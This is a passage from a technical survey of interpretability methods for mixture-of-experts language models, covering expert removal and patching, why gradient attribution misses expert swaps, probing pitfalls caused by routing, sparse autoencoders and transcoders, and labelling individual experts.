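Patching in an expert's output measures what the expert adds, while removing the expert measures how well the rest of the model works without it. The result of removal depends on which of the previous section's masking rules the code uses. In the clean run above, the layer's output is 4.24. Removing expert 2 lowers it to 3.10 if the slot stays empty, raises it to 5.00 if expert 1 takes all the weight, and lowers it to 3.60 if the router brings in expert 3.

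Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, a paper on pruning experts, derive exact formulas for the last two cases. Let $y$ be the layer's routed output. If the remaining weights are rescaled, removing expert $i$ changes the output by

$$\frac{g_i}{1-g_i}\,\lVert E_i(u) - y\rVert$$

If the router brings in expert $r$, whose weight on the same scale would be $g_r$, the change is

$$\frac{\lVert g_i\,(E_i(u)-y) - g_r\,(E_r(u)-y)\rVert}{1-g_i+g_r}$$

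Both formulas depend on how far an expert's output is from the mixture, so the size of the output alone can be misleading. In the paper's example, three equally weighted experts output 8, 3 and 10, and removing the first changes the mixture least. If the third expert outputs −10 instead, removing the second changes the mixture least, although the weights and output sizes are the same.

These formulas describe one layer, and the effect on the whole model is harder to predict. Song and Zheng masked 32 experts in each of six layers, one at a time, and let the router choose again. The rank correlation between the second formula and the change in the model's predictions averaged 0.31 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.18 in GLM-4.7-Flash. A null result from removing an expert is therefore weak evidence that the expert contributes nothing. Athmaram and colleagues found no reliable selective effect from removing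 one expert, but the model may have compensated.

Testing the effect of the routed set requires changing which experts are in it. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) sampled other expert sets of the same size at the final MoE layer, recomputed the gate weights, ran those experts and measured the next-token loss. No router comes after that layer, so later rerouting can't affect the result for that token.

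### Tracing a fact to one expert

Lu and colleagues asked whether the effect of patching a whole MoE block can be traced to a single expert. They used facts from CounterFact, such as the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", for which the true answer is "Virginia" and the false alternative is "Milan". The score is the logit of the true answer minus that of the false one.

To corrupt a run, they left the text unchanged and added random noise to the subject's embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embedding matrix. Since the text is the same, every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. They kept facts whose true and false answers are single tokens, whose clean score is at least 1.0, and whose score drops by at least 0.5 under the noise. This gave 256 facts for each model. They used 128 of these (the discovery cases) to choose a layer and an expert,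 and tested that choice on the other 128 (the validation cases). Without this split, the best of many layers and experts could look important by chance.

They first patched the block output at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time. On the discovery cases, this worked best at layer 44 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and layer 19 in Mixtral. They then defined the contribution of expert $e$ in a run as

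$$c_e(x) = \mathrm{MoE}(x) - \mathrm{MoE}_{\setminus e}(x)$$

The second term is the block's output without that expert, with no replacement and no rescaling of the other weights. In these two models, the contribution is $g_e E_e(u)$, or zero if the router didn't select the expert. In Gemma 4, which normalises the sum of the expert outputs, leaving out one expert also rescales the others, so the contribution differs from $g_e E_e(u)$.

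The patch for one expert is the difference between its contributions in the two runs, added to the corrupted run's block output:

$$\delta_e = c_e(x_{\mathrm{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\mathrm{corrupted}})$$

In the toy layer, the patch for expert 2 adds its clean contribution, the patch for expert 3 subtracts its corrupted contribution, and the patch for expert 4 is zero. Because routing is fixed, applying only the patch for expert 2 leaves experts 1 and 3 in place, so the gate weights total 1.38, which the router would never produce.

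The patches of all the experts used in either run add up to the difference between the two block outputs, so patching them together should have the same effect as patching the block. Comparing the two effects is a useful check on the code. In Mixtral, the combined patch recovered 0.490 and the block patch 0.457, a gap that probably comes from rounding.

Lu and colleagues considered only experts that were active in at least 64 of the 128 clean discovery runs, and chose the one whose patch recovered the most on average. Without this minimum, they could have chosen an expert that was active for only two facts and happened to help on both. They measured specificity as the chosen expert's recovery minus the average recovery of other experts active at that layer on the same prompt.

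| Validation result | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Block patch | layer 44: +0.901 | layer 19: +0.457 |
| Patch for the chosen expert | expert 69: +0.463 | expert 6: +0.099 |
| Specificity (95% interval) | +0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) |

In Qwen3, patching expert 69 has about half the effect of patching the whole block. But the noise had lowered the score by about 5.7 on average, and patching the block recovered only about 16% of that drop, while patching the expert recovered about 8%. Patching the expert never made the true answer the model's first choice. When the researchers varied the noise from one to four times the embedding standard deviation, the share of the drop that the expert recovered stayed at about 8%.

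### Controls for the chosen expert

Expert 69 might do well only because the router gives it a large weight. In the gate-matched control, the researchers took the 116 cases in which expert 69 was active in the clean run and compared it with the active expert whose gate weight was closest. Expert 69 still recovered 0.459 more than the matched expert.

Two experts with similar weights can still have patch vectors of different lengths. The equal-norm control shortens the longer vector to the length of the shorter one. Under this control, expert 69's advantage fell to 0.188, so length accounts for much of it, but expert 69's patch also points in a more useful direction.

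The shuffled-fact control tests whether the patch would help with any fact. The researchers added expert 69's patch from one fact to the corrupted run of another. The average effect was −0.032, compared with +0.463 when the patch and the run came from the same fact.

Expert 69 is still only one of several contributors. Among the active experts, it had the largest effect in 53 of the 115 cases where they could be ranked. Its effect also depended on the type of fact, averaging +1.39 on five facts about where people worked but +0.02 on seven about genres.

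In Mixtral, the chosen expert, expert 6, recovered less than the other active expert. A larger sample with looser filters gave a specificity of −0.124, with an interval that just included zero. It is safer to conclude that expert 6 isn't special, though the researchers didn't rule out that other experts are important for particular facts.

Patching both of Mixtral's clean experts together worked better. The pair scored 0.303 higher than the average of eight randomly chosen pairs. This comparison favors the clean pair, because patching an expert that was inactive in both runs changes nothing. When both runs use the same two experts, 15 of the 27 other possible pairs contain no active expert and can't recover anything. A stricter comparison uses only the 70 cases in which the runs used different experts, and draws the other pairs only from experts active in at least one run. The clean pair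 still scored 0.176 higher. Each patch is a sum of separate contributions, so this advantage doesn't show that the two experts work together.

### Cases with exactly zero effect

The patch for the chosen expert had exactly zero effect in 26 of the 128 validation cases in Qwen3 and 54 in Mixtral. If the router selected the expert in neither run, its contribution to both is zero, so the patch is zero too. An expert selected only in the corrupted run has a non-zero patch, because the patch subtracts its contribution.

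Some of the zeros occurred even though the expert was active. Qwen3's expert 69 was active in 116 clean runs and Mixtral's expert 6 in 83, so inactivity explains at most 12 of the zeros in Qwen3 and 45 in Mixtral. In at least 14 other cases in Qwen3 and 9 in Mixtral, the expert ran but the score didn't change. A likely reason is that the effect was smaller than the rounding step of the logits.

Lu and colleagues kept the zeros in their averages. Dropping them would raise Mixtral's average from 0.099 to about 0.17, but the result would no longer describe the expert's effect across all the facts. It would also make rarely used experts look better than they are. A dead hook also gives exact zeros, so it's worth logging whether the expert was active in each run and whether its patch was zero.

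### Why gradients miss expert swaps

Testing every active expert separately takes at least 384 forward passes per prompt in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with eight active experts each. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that estimates all the effects from one backward pass. If $M$ is the score and $\delta$ is the change to activation $a$, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

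Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the error of this estimate in dense models. The main part of the error is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Computing this term in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The correction assumes that the score changes smoothly from $a$ to $a + \delta$, and a change of experts breaks that assumption.

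The routed output can be written as

$$y = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[i \in S]\; g_i\, E_i(u)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i \in S]$ is 1 if the router selects expert $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The gate weights have ordinary derivatives. The selection has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the exact point of a swap, where it has none. As *ProbMoE* (2026) explains, standard backpropagation treats the selected set as fixed and keeps only the gate-weight term.

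In the toy layer's clean run, the gradient for expert 3's logit is exactly zero, but raising that logit by slightly more than 0.1 would give expert 3 more than a third of the routed output. In a model that doesn't rescale its gate weights, the gradient isn't zero but is still misleading, because it measures how a higher logit for expert 3 shrinks the weights of experts 1 and 2 and leaves out what expert 3 would add if it ran.

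As described earlier, taking more steps barely helped Xu and colleagues, and their formula shows why. If $f(t)$ is the score as the patch grows from nothing at $t = 0$ to full strength at $t = 1$, then

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \text{jump}_j$$

where each jump is the sudden change in the score at a swap. More steps improve only the estimate of the integral. The reliability score that Zhang and Wang propose for flagging bad estimates has the same weakness. It compares first and second derivatives at the starting point, so it can look good even when a swap occurs further along.

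In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured the effect on integrated gradients in OLMoE. This method adds up gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. The input tokens' scores should sum to the total change in the output. The table shows the median share of that change that the scores did not account for, over 60 questions.

| Steps | Experts chosen again at each step | Experts held fixed |
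|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Holding the experts fixed reduced the error a lot, but a sizeable error remained. The scores from the ordinary method still ranked tokens better than chance. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of score, that order beat random orders for 91% of the targets. Gradients can therefore help researchers choose what to test, even when they don't reliably estimate the size of an effect.

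Some training methods use a straight-through estimator to give every expert a gradient. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a forward pass that selects $k$ experts as usual and a backward pass that treats the selection as if it changed nothing. The resulting gradient is for a different function from the one the model computes, so it may not match the effect of a patch.

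### Attribution methods for MoE models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, avoid the router's gradient. They take the residual stream $x$ just before the expert layer, add one expert's weighted output, and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer $w$ rises:

$$I_j = \log p(w \mid x + g_j E_j(u)) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

If the probability of "Ottawa" rises from 2% to 6%, the expert's score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The method uses the gate weights from the actual run, so no derivative has to pass through the expert selection. The score measures only the expert's direct effect on the answer, so an expert that helps by changing what later layers do, including which experts they use, can get a low score. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single neurons inside the experts.

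Li and colleagues also checked experts by blocking them. In Qwen1.5-MoE, blocking the ten experts that the model used most often for questions about capital cities lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.71 to 0.40. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first. Blocking only the most used expert lowered it to 0.68. For questions about birthplaces, blocking the top ten lowered it only from 0.85 to 0.81.

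Another of their experiments shows how an edit outside the expert layers can act through routing. Suppressing one attention head lowered the average gating probability of the top four experts by 54% and the mean reciprocal rank by 29%. Forcing one expert to run brought the mean reciprocal rank back to 85% of its original value, reversing about half of the loss if the head was still suppressed. Forcing other experts as a control would show whether that particular expert matters.

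Xu and colleagues instead correct the gradient estimate. Using expert outputs recorded in the clean run, they approximate the effect of an edit twice, once letting the choice of later experts change and once holding it fixed. They then add the difference to a second-order gradient estimate. Out of 32 candidate edits in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this method found 79% of the five strongest, compared with 63% for a five-step gradient method. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, it found 83% compared with 78%, a gain about as large as its standard error. Accuracy also improved much less in bf16 than in 32-bit precision. The method isn't yet a practical shortcut, since it took nearly two minutes per question in Qwen3.6, while running all 32 edits directly took 2.3 seconds.

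### A patching protocol

1. Use clean and corrupted prompts with matching token positions. Log the routed sets and gate weights of both runs at every patched position.
2. Run the earlier tests for a live hook. Then check that the patches of all the active experts together match the block patch. If the model has a shared expert, include its change as well.
3. Choose layers and experts on one half of the prompts and report results on the other half. Gradients can narrow the search, but also test some components with low scores, because a swap can hide a large effect.
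4. Patch the whole block output first. If the runs used different experts, combine the input of each run with the routing of the other to see how much each matters.
5. Patch single experts only where the block patch works. Compare each with active experts of similar gate weight and with patches of equal length, and try its patch on other facts. Keep the zeros in the averages.
6. Repeat the main patches with later routing fixed at the corrupted run's values. Report both results for individual prompts as well as on average, since differences in opposite directions can cancel.
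7. Test removal separately, and state whether the place stays empty, the other weights are rescaled, or the router chooses a replacement.

The table lists what an experimenter can claim if the effect is larger than the noise floor and the matching controls.

| Variant | Claim it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patch before a router, free routing | The patched activation affects the answer | Whether it acts by changing the experts |
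| The same patch, fixed routing | It affects the answer even without a change of experts | How large the effect is when routers can respond |
| Whole block output | This layer's output helps restore the answer | Which experts are responsible, and whether the input or the routing matters more |
| One expert's contribution | This expert's output, as weighted in these runs, helps more than that of matched experts | Whether the model needs the expert |
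| Summed contributions of the routed set | These experts' outputs help more than those of other active sets of the same size | Whether the experts depend on each other |
| Another set of the same size, gate weights recomputed | The choice of experts matters for this input | Which expert in the set makes the difference |
| Removal of one expert | The model does worse without it under the stated replacement rule | What the expert contributes when it runs |
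| Gradient or log-probability score | The component is worth testing with a patch | The size of its effect |

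## Probing states, routers and expert outputs

In an MoE model, a linear probe can predict a label just by detecting which experts ran, so a good score may reflect the routing rather than what the experts computed. How easily this happens depends on which activations the probe reads.

| Site | What a good score means | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, $x$ | Something up to this point has written the information | Earlier experts leave traces of the routing |
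| Router input, $u$ | The router and the experts both receive the information | The same direction in $x$ has different coordinates |
| Router logits, $z$ | The information can affect which experts run | Many other things correlate with the routing |
| One expert's output, $E_i(u)$ | The expert writes the information for tokens it receives | The router chose those tokens |
| Summed block output | This layer adds the information | A poor score doesn't mean the stream lacks it |

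Probes on the final token of a text seem to work about as well on MoE models as on dense ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained such probes on a million labels to tell true statements from false ones. The error was 0.044 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared with a predicted 0.028 for a dense model of its total size and 0.089 for one of its active size. The error for Gemma 4 26B-A4B also fell between its two predictions, and on a log scale both models' errors were closer to the prediction for total size.

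A probe direction $p$ trained on the router's input $u$ needs converting before use on the residual stream $x$. Since $u = Dx/\rho(x)$, where $D$ holds the learned scales and $\rho(x)$ is the size of $x$, the matching direction in $x$ is $Dp$. Normalisation removes the length of $x$, so the probe can't use it.

A linear probe on the router logits $z$ is a restricted version of a linear probe on $u$. Its score $q \cdot z$ equals $(W^\top q) \cdot u$, so it can use only router-visible directions. With unlimited data, it can't beat the best linear probe on $u$. With few labels, it might do better than a probe trained on $u$, because in Qwen3-30B-A3B it has 128 inputs instead of 2,048.

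At the block output, a linear probe's score splits exactly into one term per expert:

$$p \cdot y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,\bigl(p \cdot E_i(u)\bigr)$$

In the toy layer from the first section, experts 1 and 2 have gate weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If $p \cdot E_1(u) = 1$ and $p \cdot E_2(u) = 4$, they contribute 0.62 and 1.52, so expert 2 supplies 71% of the score despite its smaller gate weight. A shared expert adds one more term.

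### The router chooses the training sample

An expert's output exists only for the tokens routed to it. Suppose half of 1,000 tokens are code, and the router sends an expert 90 code tokens and 10 others. A probe that always predicts "code" is right 90% of the time on this expert's tokens without using the expert's output. The baseline therefore has to come from the tokens the expert received (90%), not from the whole dataset (50%).

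Selection can also change what the probe learns. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) mentions an expert that runs on C preprocessor directives and also on spices and herbs. A probe trained on that expert's output to detect code could score well by recognising cooking and labelling everything else "code". It would then mislabel any other kind of text as code.

Comparisons between experts have the same problem. *SAFEx* (2025) compares probes on the outputs of selected experts with probes on the outputs of five randomly chosen experts. This comparison is easiest to interpret when both sets of probes use the same tokens, or at least samples with the same mix of labels and topics. The samples can also be small. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives one token in 16, or 62,500 out of a million.

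An experimenter can avoid the router's selection of tokens by running the expert on every token. But many of those inputs will be unlike the ones the router normally sends it, so the probe will show what the expert could compute rather than what it contributes to the model.

Probe results also depend on whether the stored value is the expert's raw output $E_i(u)$ or its gate-weighted output $g_i E_i(u)$. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) uses the weighted output to find the passages where an expert is most active, because that is what the expert adds to the residual stream. But the weighted output includes the router's score, so when it is probed, a label that correlates with the gate weight can look as if the expert had computed it.

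### Zeros for experts that didn't run

To get inputs of equal length, a script might store the outputs of all the experts side by side, with zeros for those the router didn't select. A linear probe can then detect which experts ran. If expert 3's average output when it runs is $\mu_3$, a probe with weights $\mu_3$ on expert 3's entries and zeros elsewhere gives a positive score on average when expert 3 runs and exactly zero when it doesn't.

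One way to detect this is to replace every non-zero output of expert $i$ with the average of those outputs, $\mu_i$, and retrain the probe, so that its inputs contain only the routing. If the score hardly falls, the original probe may not have needed the content of the outputs. Subtracting $\mu_i$ from each non-zero output removes most of the routing cue for a linear probe, but a nonlinear probe can still distinguish zero vectors from non-zero ones.

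### Using a probe on a steered model

A probe is trained on outputs from the experts that the router chooses in clean runs, but steering may cause the router to choose different ones. In the patching section's example, the same input gave a layer output of 4.24 with experts 1 and 2, and 3.40 with experts 1 and 3. If a probe's threshold were 4, this swap alone would change the prediction.

The steering vector can also change the probe's score directly. If $v$ is still in the residual stream where the probe reads, it adds $\alpha\,(p \cdot v)$ to the score whether or not the model uses $v$. This can happen in dense models too.

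An experimenter can separate these effects by measuring the probe's accuracy on the steered model with routing fixed and with routing free, and by comparing tokens whose selected experts changed with tokens whose experts stayed the same. If accuracy falls only on the tokens whose experts changed, retraining the probe on some steered runs may help.

### What the router-visible part contains

Ye and colleagues (April 2026) used probes to study what kind of information affects routing. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GLM-4.5-Air and Granite-4-Tiny on about two million tokens of web text. At every MoE layer, they split the hidden state into router-visible and router-blind parts, using the projection described in the section on routing drift. They then trained a probe on each part to predict the highest-scoring expert at that layer and at the next.

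| Part of the hidden state | Top expert at this layer | Top expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | about 99% | about 35% |
| Router-blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% accuracy from the visible part is mainly a check on the method, because the router computes its logits from that part. The 67% accuracy from the blind part is a warning for anyone who interprets probes. The blind part has no direct effect on the current layer's logits, but it still predicts the top expert because it is correlated with the visible part in real text.

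The researchers interpret the right-hand column as a hand-off: experts use the blind part to prepare what the next router will read. The blind part was also stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.75–0.90 between neighbouring layers in most of the network, while the visible part changed much more. But some of this difference would appear even if the hidden state never changed. Each router has its own visible directions, so projecting the same vector onto two routers' small visible spaces can give very different results, while their blind spaces overlap almost completely and so give similar ones.

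They also probed both parts for language, token identity (among the 100 most common tokens) and position in the sequence. In every model, all three were mainly in the blind part. The gap was largest in the middle layers, where the visible part contained almost none of this information.

Size may explain part of the gap, since in gpt-oss-20b the visible part has 32 dimensions for a probe to use and the blind part has 2,848. A random 32-dimensional subspace would be a fairer comparison for the visible part, but the paper doesn't report one for these three features.

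### How much the expert choices reveal

A token can often be identified from the experts that process it. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recorded which four of the 32 experts ran at each of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers, but not the logits or gate weights. Given one token's record, a small neural network identified the exact token 63.1% of the time, from a vocabulary of about 201,000. A transformer given the records of 32 consecutive tokens identified 91.2% of them.

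The two results are compatible. One layer of gpt-oss-20b can route a token to any of 35,960 sets of experts, so its routing carries at most 15.1 bits, while identifying one token from the whole vocabulary can take up to 17.6 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp put the upper limit for all the layers together at about 206 bits per token. Their record also includes the first and last layers, where Ye and colleagues found more surface information in the visible part. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't measure accuracy for smaller sets of layers, so it's unknown how much the middle layers contribute.

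Routing also depends on meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, used in either the same sense or different senses. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models to define the word and counted how many experts its two occurrences shared at each layer. To compare models, they rescaled the counts so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical sets. Mixtral picks two of eight experts, so two random picks would share 0.5 experts on average, and an observed average of 1.25 gives a score of 0.5.

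All three models shared fewer experts when the senses differed. The gap was largest in the intermediate layers and grew with model size. The researchers note that DeepSeek-R1 also has many more experts and a different training history, so scale may not be the cause. Topic could also explain the gap, because sentences that use a word in two senses probably differ more in topic too, and routing depends strongly on topic.

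### Clusters of expert paths

Ye and colleagues argue that a token's path through the experts in several layers is more informative about the token than any single expert is. From about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens, they grouped those with the same top expert at each of layers 8–16 in gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

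To test whether the visible part is responsible, they clustered the visible part, the blind part and the full hidden state separately. At each layer they sorted the vectors into 32 clusters, one for each expert in the layer, and then grouped tokens that shared a cluster at all nine layers. They sampled 100 groups of each kind, dropped the roughly 5% that an automated scorer couldn't interpret, and counted the distinct tokens among ten members of each group.

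| Vectors clustered | Distinct tokens out of ten |
|---|---|
| Router-visible part | 4.3 |
| Router-blind part | 1.1 |
| Full hidden state | 1.4 |

Groups from the blind part mostly repeated a single token, while groups from the visible part contained different tokens with a related meaning or function. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in all three cases, so the difference is in what the tokens in a group share, not in how easy the groups are to describe. As with the probes, comparing with a random 32-dimensional subspace would show how much of the difference comes from the small size of the visible part.

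This work supports only the narrow causal claim that, within a layer, the visible part determines the order of the router logits, apart from the effects of normalisation and router biases described earlier. The clusters show which tokens take the same path, but the researchers never changed a path to test its effect on the model. Athmaram and colleagues later did, and the effect varied by concept, as described earlier.

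### Where sparse autoencoders attach

Probes need labels chosen in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. How the SAE relates to the experts depends on where in the model it is attached.

Most public SAEs for MoE models read the residual stream. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 50 or 100 latents active per token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAE suites and confirms that Qwen-Scope has none at the attention or feed-forward outputs. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* (2025) hosts a set by Andy Arditi that reads the residual stream after a layer. A latent at these sites may come from the embedding, attention or any expert up to that point, so it can't be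 attributed to one expert. Qwen-Scope's SAEs for the two MoE models were trained on the base versions, so anyone using them on a chat version should check the reconstruction error first.

Residual-stream SAEs can still help predict the routing. Lasy and colleagues trained one classifier per expert on the latents active before the layer's attention block. The classifiers' average F1 score was 0.740 in OLMoE and 0.730 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.564 and 0.296 for a table of which tokens each expert usually receives. Classifiers that used the largest residual-stream coordinates instead, with the same number active, scored 0.666 and 0.586. The next section covers the expert explanations they built from these latents.

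Olson and colleagues attached an SAE to the router's input at layer 7 of DeepSeek-R1. They found that tokens activating the same "Wait" latent, such as "probably" and "attempt", often shared experts. This is weak evidence that experts specialise in a kind of reasoning, because these tokens share a component of the router's input and some overlap is expected. In the paper's own baseline, three of the five highlighted experts were also often chosen for words like "reactor" and "microscope".

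Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs on the summed block output so that they could assign latents to experts. Before the activation function, each latent is a linear function of that output plus a constant, so it splits into one term per expert, as a probe score does. They trained one SAE with about a million latents at each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested the SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens. At layer 30, the expert with the largest gate weight had 23% of the total weight on average, while the expert contributing most to a latent supplied 51% of the positive contributions.

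Sorting exaggerates this contrast. If each expert's contribution varied at random from token to token, the largest share would still exceed the largest gate weight. Zhuo and colleagues also averaged each expert's share over all tokens, which is a better test. They counted an expert as dominating a latent if its share was at least 20%. Between 57% and 62% of latents had exactly one such expert. However, an expert can pass 20% by chance for latents that fire on only a few tokens. The shares also depend on how often the router picks an expert, since an expert that doesn't run counts as zero. The researchers suggest that removing an expert should mainly affect the latents it dominates, but they haven't tested this.

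| SAEs | Model | Site | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, all layers | Residual stream | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Neuronpedia | gpt-oss-20b | Residual stream | 131,000 |
| Lasy and colleagues | OLMoE, four layers | Residual stream | 33,000 |
| Olson and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, layer 7 | Router input | 29,000 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, layers 4, 30 and 46 | Summed block output | 1,049,000 |

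### Transcoders and neurons

A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, so it can replace the block when researchers trace a computation. For an MoE block, it would also have to imitate the router. A transcoder with a continuous activation function can't reproduce the jump in the output when the set of selected experts changes. Training one transcoder per expert avoids the jump, but each transcoder then trains only on the tokens routed to its expert, which are again a selected sample.

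*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, but used neurons instead for its MoE experiments. In several of the dense models, about half or more of the transcoder activity in late layers came from features that nearly copy a single neuron, which suggests that neurons are often good enough. MoE models also have many more neurons to choose from. Gemma 4 26B-A4B had a matching neuron for 20.1% of the two-word phrases tested. Neurons in a dense model matched almost none, while a transcoder matched 75.6%.

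The same researchers used 23 short prompts to trace the influence of Gemma 4's neurons. One or two routed experts accounted for most of the routed experts' influence in a layer. In most layers, though, the routed experts together had less influence than the shared expert. The researchers think this difference may be an artefact of the tracing method. Probing only the routed experts of such a model could miss much of the computation.

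### A routing-only baseline

The most useful control is a classifier whose only input is the routing. For labels that apply to a whole prompt, *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) counts how often each expert runs at each layer, divides each count by the layer's total, and joins the results into one vector. With 16 layers of 64 experts, the vector has 1,024 numbers. For labels on single tokens, a vector of ones and zeros can mark which experts ran.

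The baseline should use routing only from layers up to the probed site, because later routing reflects later computation. It should also include a nonlinear classifier, because Nuriyev and Kulp got their results with neural networks and report that earlier work with logistic regression recovered much less.

If the routing-only baseline matches the activation probe, the label can be read from the routing, and the probe's score is no evidence that the experts' outputs contain anything more. Training a third classifier on both inputs shows whether the activations add anything. A routing-only classifier can also be useful by itself. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) feeds routing data from vision-language models to a detector that determines when the model should re-examine an image.

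### Splitting the test by expert

A probe can score well across all tokens by detecting only which expert ran. Suppose two experts each receive half the tokens, and 85% of the first expert's tokens have the label but only 15% of the second's. This probe would be 85% accurate overall. But within each expert's tokens it always gives the same answer, so it can't distinguish those that have the label from those that don't.

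When each token goes to several experts, the experimenter can group tokens by their top expert and measure the ranking within each group. A harder test is to train the probe on tokens sent to some experts and evaluate it on tokens sent to others. A probe that has learned the content should lose little accuracy.

F1 scores will be hard to compare across the groups because the groups will contain different shares of positive examples. Always answering "yes" gives $F_1 = 2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the share of positives. Lasy and colleagues point out that this is 0.67 on a balanced test but 0.26 when 15% of the examples are positive. They give this as one reason why they measured scores of only 0.3–0.4 for an earlier method of explaining experts, when Herbst and colleagues, who invented the method, reported scores above 0.8 for most experts.

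### Testing the probe direction

To find out whether the model uses the information, the experimenter has to change the activation. One test removes the activation's component along the probe direction, and another adds that direction as a steering vector. Both tests should measure the model's behaviour, because these edits change the probe's score whether or not the model uses the information. The random-vector and shuffled-label controls from the section on routing drift also apply here.

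In an MoE model, comparing fixed and free routing, as in the steering section, then shows whether the direction works by changing which experts run.

A null result doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information. A probe's weights are chosen to separate two groups of examples, partly by cancelling out noise, so they can give a poor direction for steering. The difference between the two groups' average activations is also worth trying. The model may also hold a second copy of the information elsewhere in the residual stream, which remains after one direction is removed.

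## Choosing what to explain: neuron, expert, routed set or path

Before reading or changing an MoE model's activations, an experimenter has to decide what to treat as a single component. The options are a neuron (one hidden unit inside an expert), a whole expert, the routed set of experts that processes a token at one layer, or the path a token takes through experts across layers. The best choice depends on what a single expert does, and researchers disagree about that. Labelling experts and switching them on or off makes sense if each has one recognisable function, but if an expert has many unrelated functions, switching it off to stop one also disrupts the rest.

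### Experts as specialists in narrow tasks

*The Expert Strikes Back* argues that experts have recognisable specialities, but narrower ones than "biology" or "code". Its first evidence comes from testing whether neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, as is common in dense models. For each of 58 concepts, from parts of speech to LaTeX, Herbst and colleagues picked the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a linear classifier on those neurons alone. Across 12 models, the classifiers performed better with expert neurons than with dense ones, and the gap was largest at $k = 1$, where the classifier uses a single neuron. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, outperformed a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion.

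The comparison favours MoE models in two ways. For each concept, it uses the best component anywhere in the model, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while a dense model has one feed-forward block per layer. Each expert's classifier also uses only the tokens routed to that expert, which can raise the share of positive examples and inflate the F1 score (see the previous section). Both effects are probably stronger in models with many experts, so they may help explain why Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than Mixtral.

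To label a whole expert, the researchers needed passages in which it was active. A high gate weight isn't enough, because the expert's output may be close to zero. They therefore scored each passage by the largest contribution that expert $i$ made to any of its tokens:

$$\mathrm{score} = \max_t\; g_i(t)\,\lVert E_i(u_t)\rVert$$

Multiplying gate weight by output length gives a score of 0.6 for an expert with a gate weight of 0.6 and an output of length 1, and 1.0 for an expert with a gate weight of 0.2 and an output of length 5. The second expert adds the longer vector to the residual stream. But the score doesn't depend on the vector's direction, and removing a large output changes little if that output is close to the layer's weighted average, as the formulas in the patching section show.

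A language model read the 20 highest-scoring passages, along with the three tokens the expert promoted most at its peaks, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model then judged which of 20 new passages fitted the label. The expert had been active in ten, and other experts from the same layer had been active in the other ten. The second model's F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts in the 14 layers tested across three models. One OLMoE expert in layer 1 handles chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and one in layer 15 closes LaTeX brackets.

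### What the causal attribution shows

The researchers also tested whether the labels predict an expert's influence on the next word. From each label, a language model wrote sentences with a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word that it should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the last "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They measured the expert's effect by direct logit attribution, which multiplies its contribution by the output weights of the target word:

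$$A = N\bigl(g_i E_i(u)\bigr)\cdot w_{\mathrm{target}}$$

Here $N$ is a linear approximation of the model's final normalisation. The test covered 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each. In most cases, the labelled expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight.

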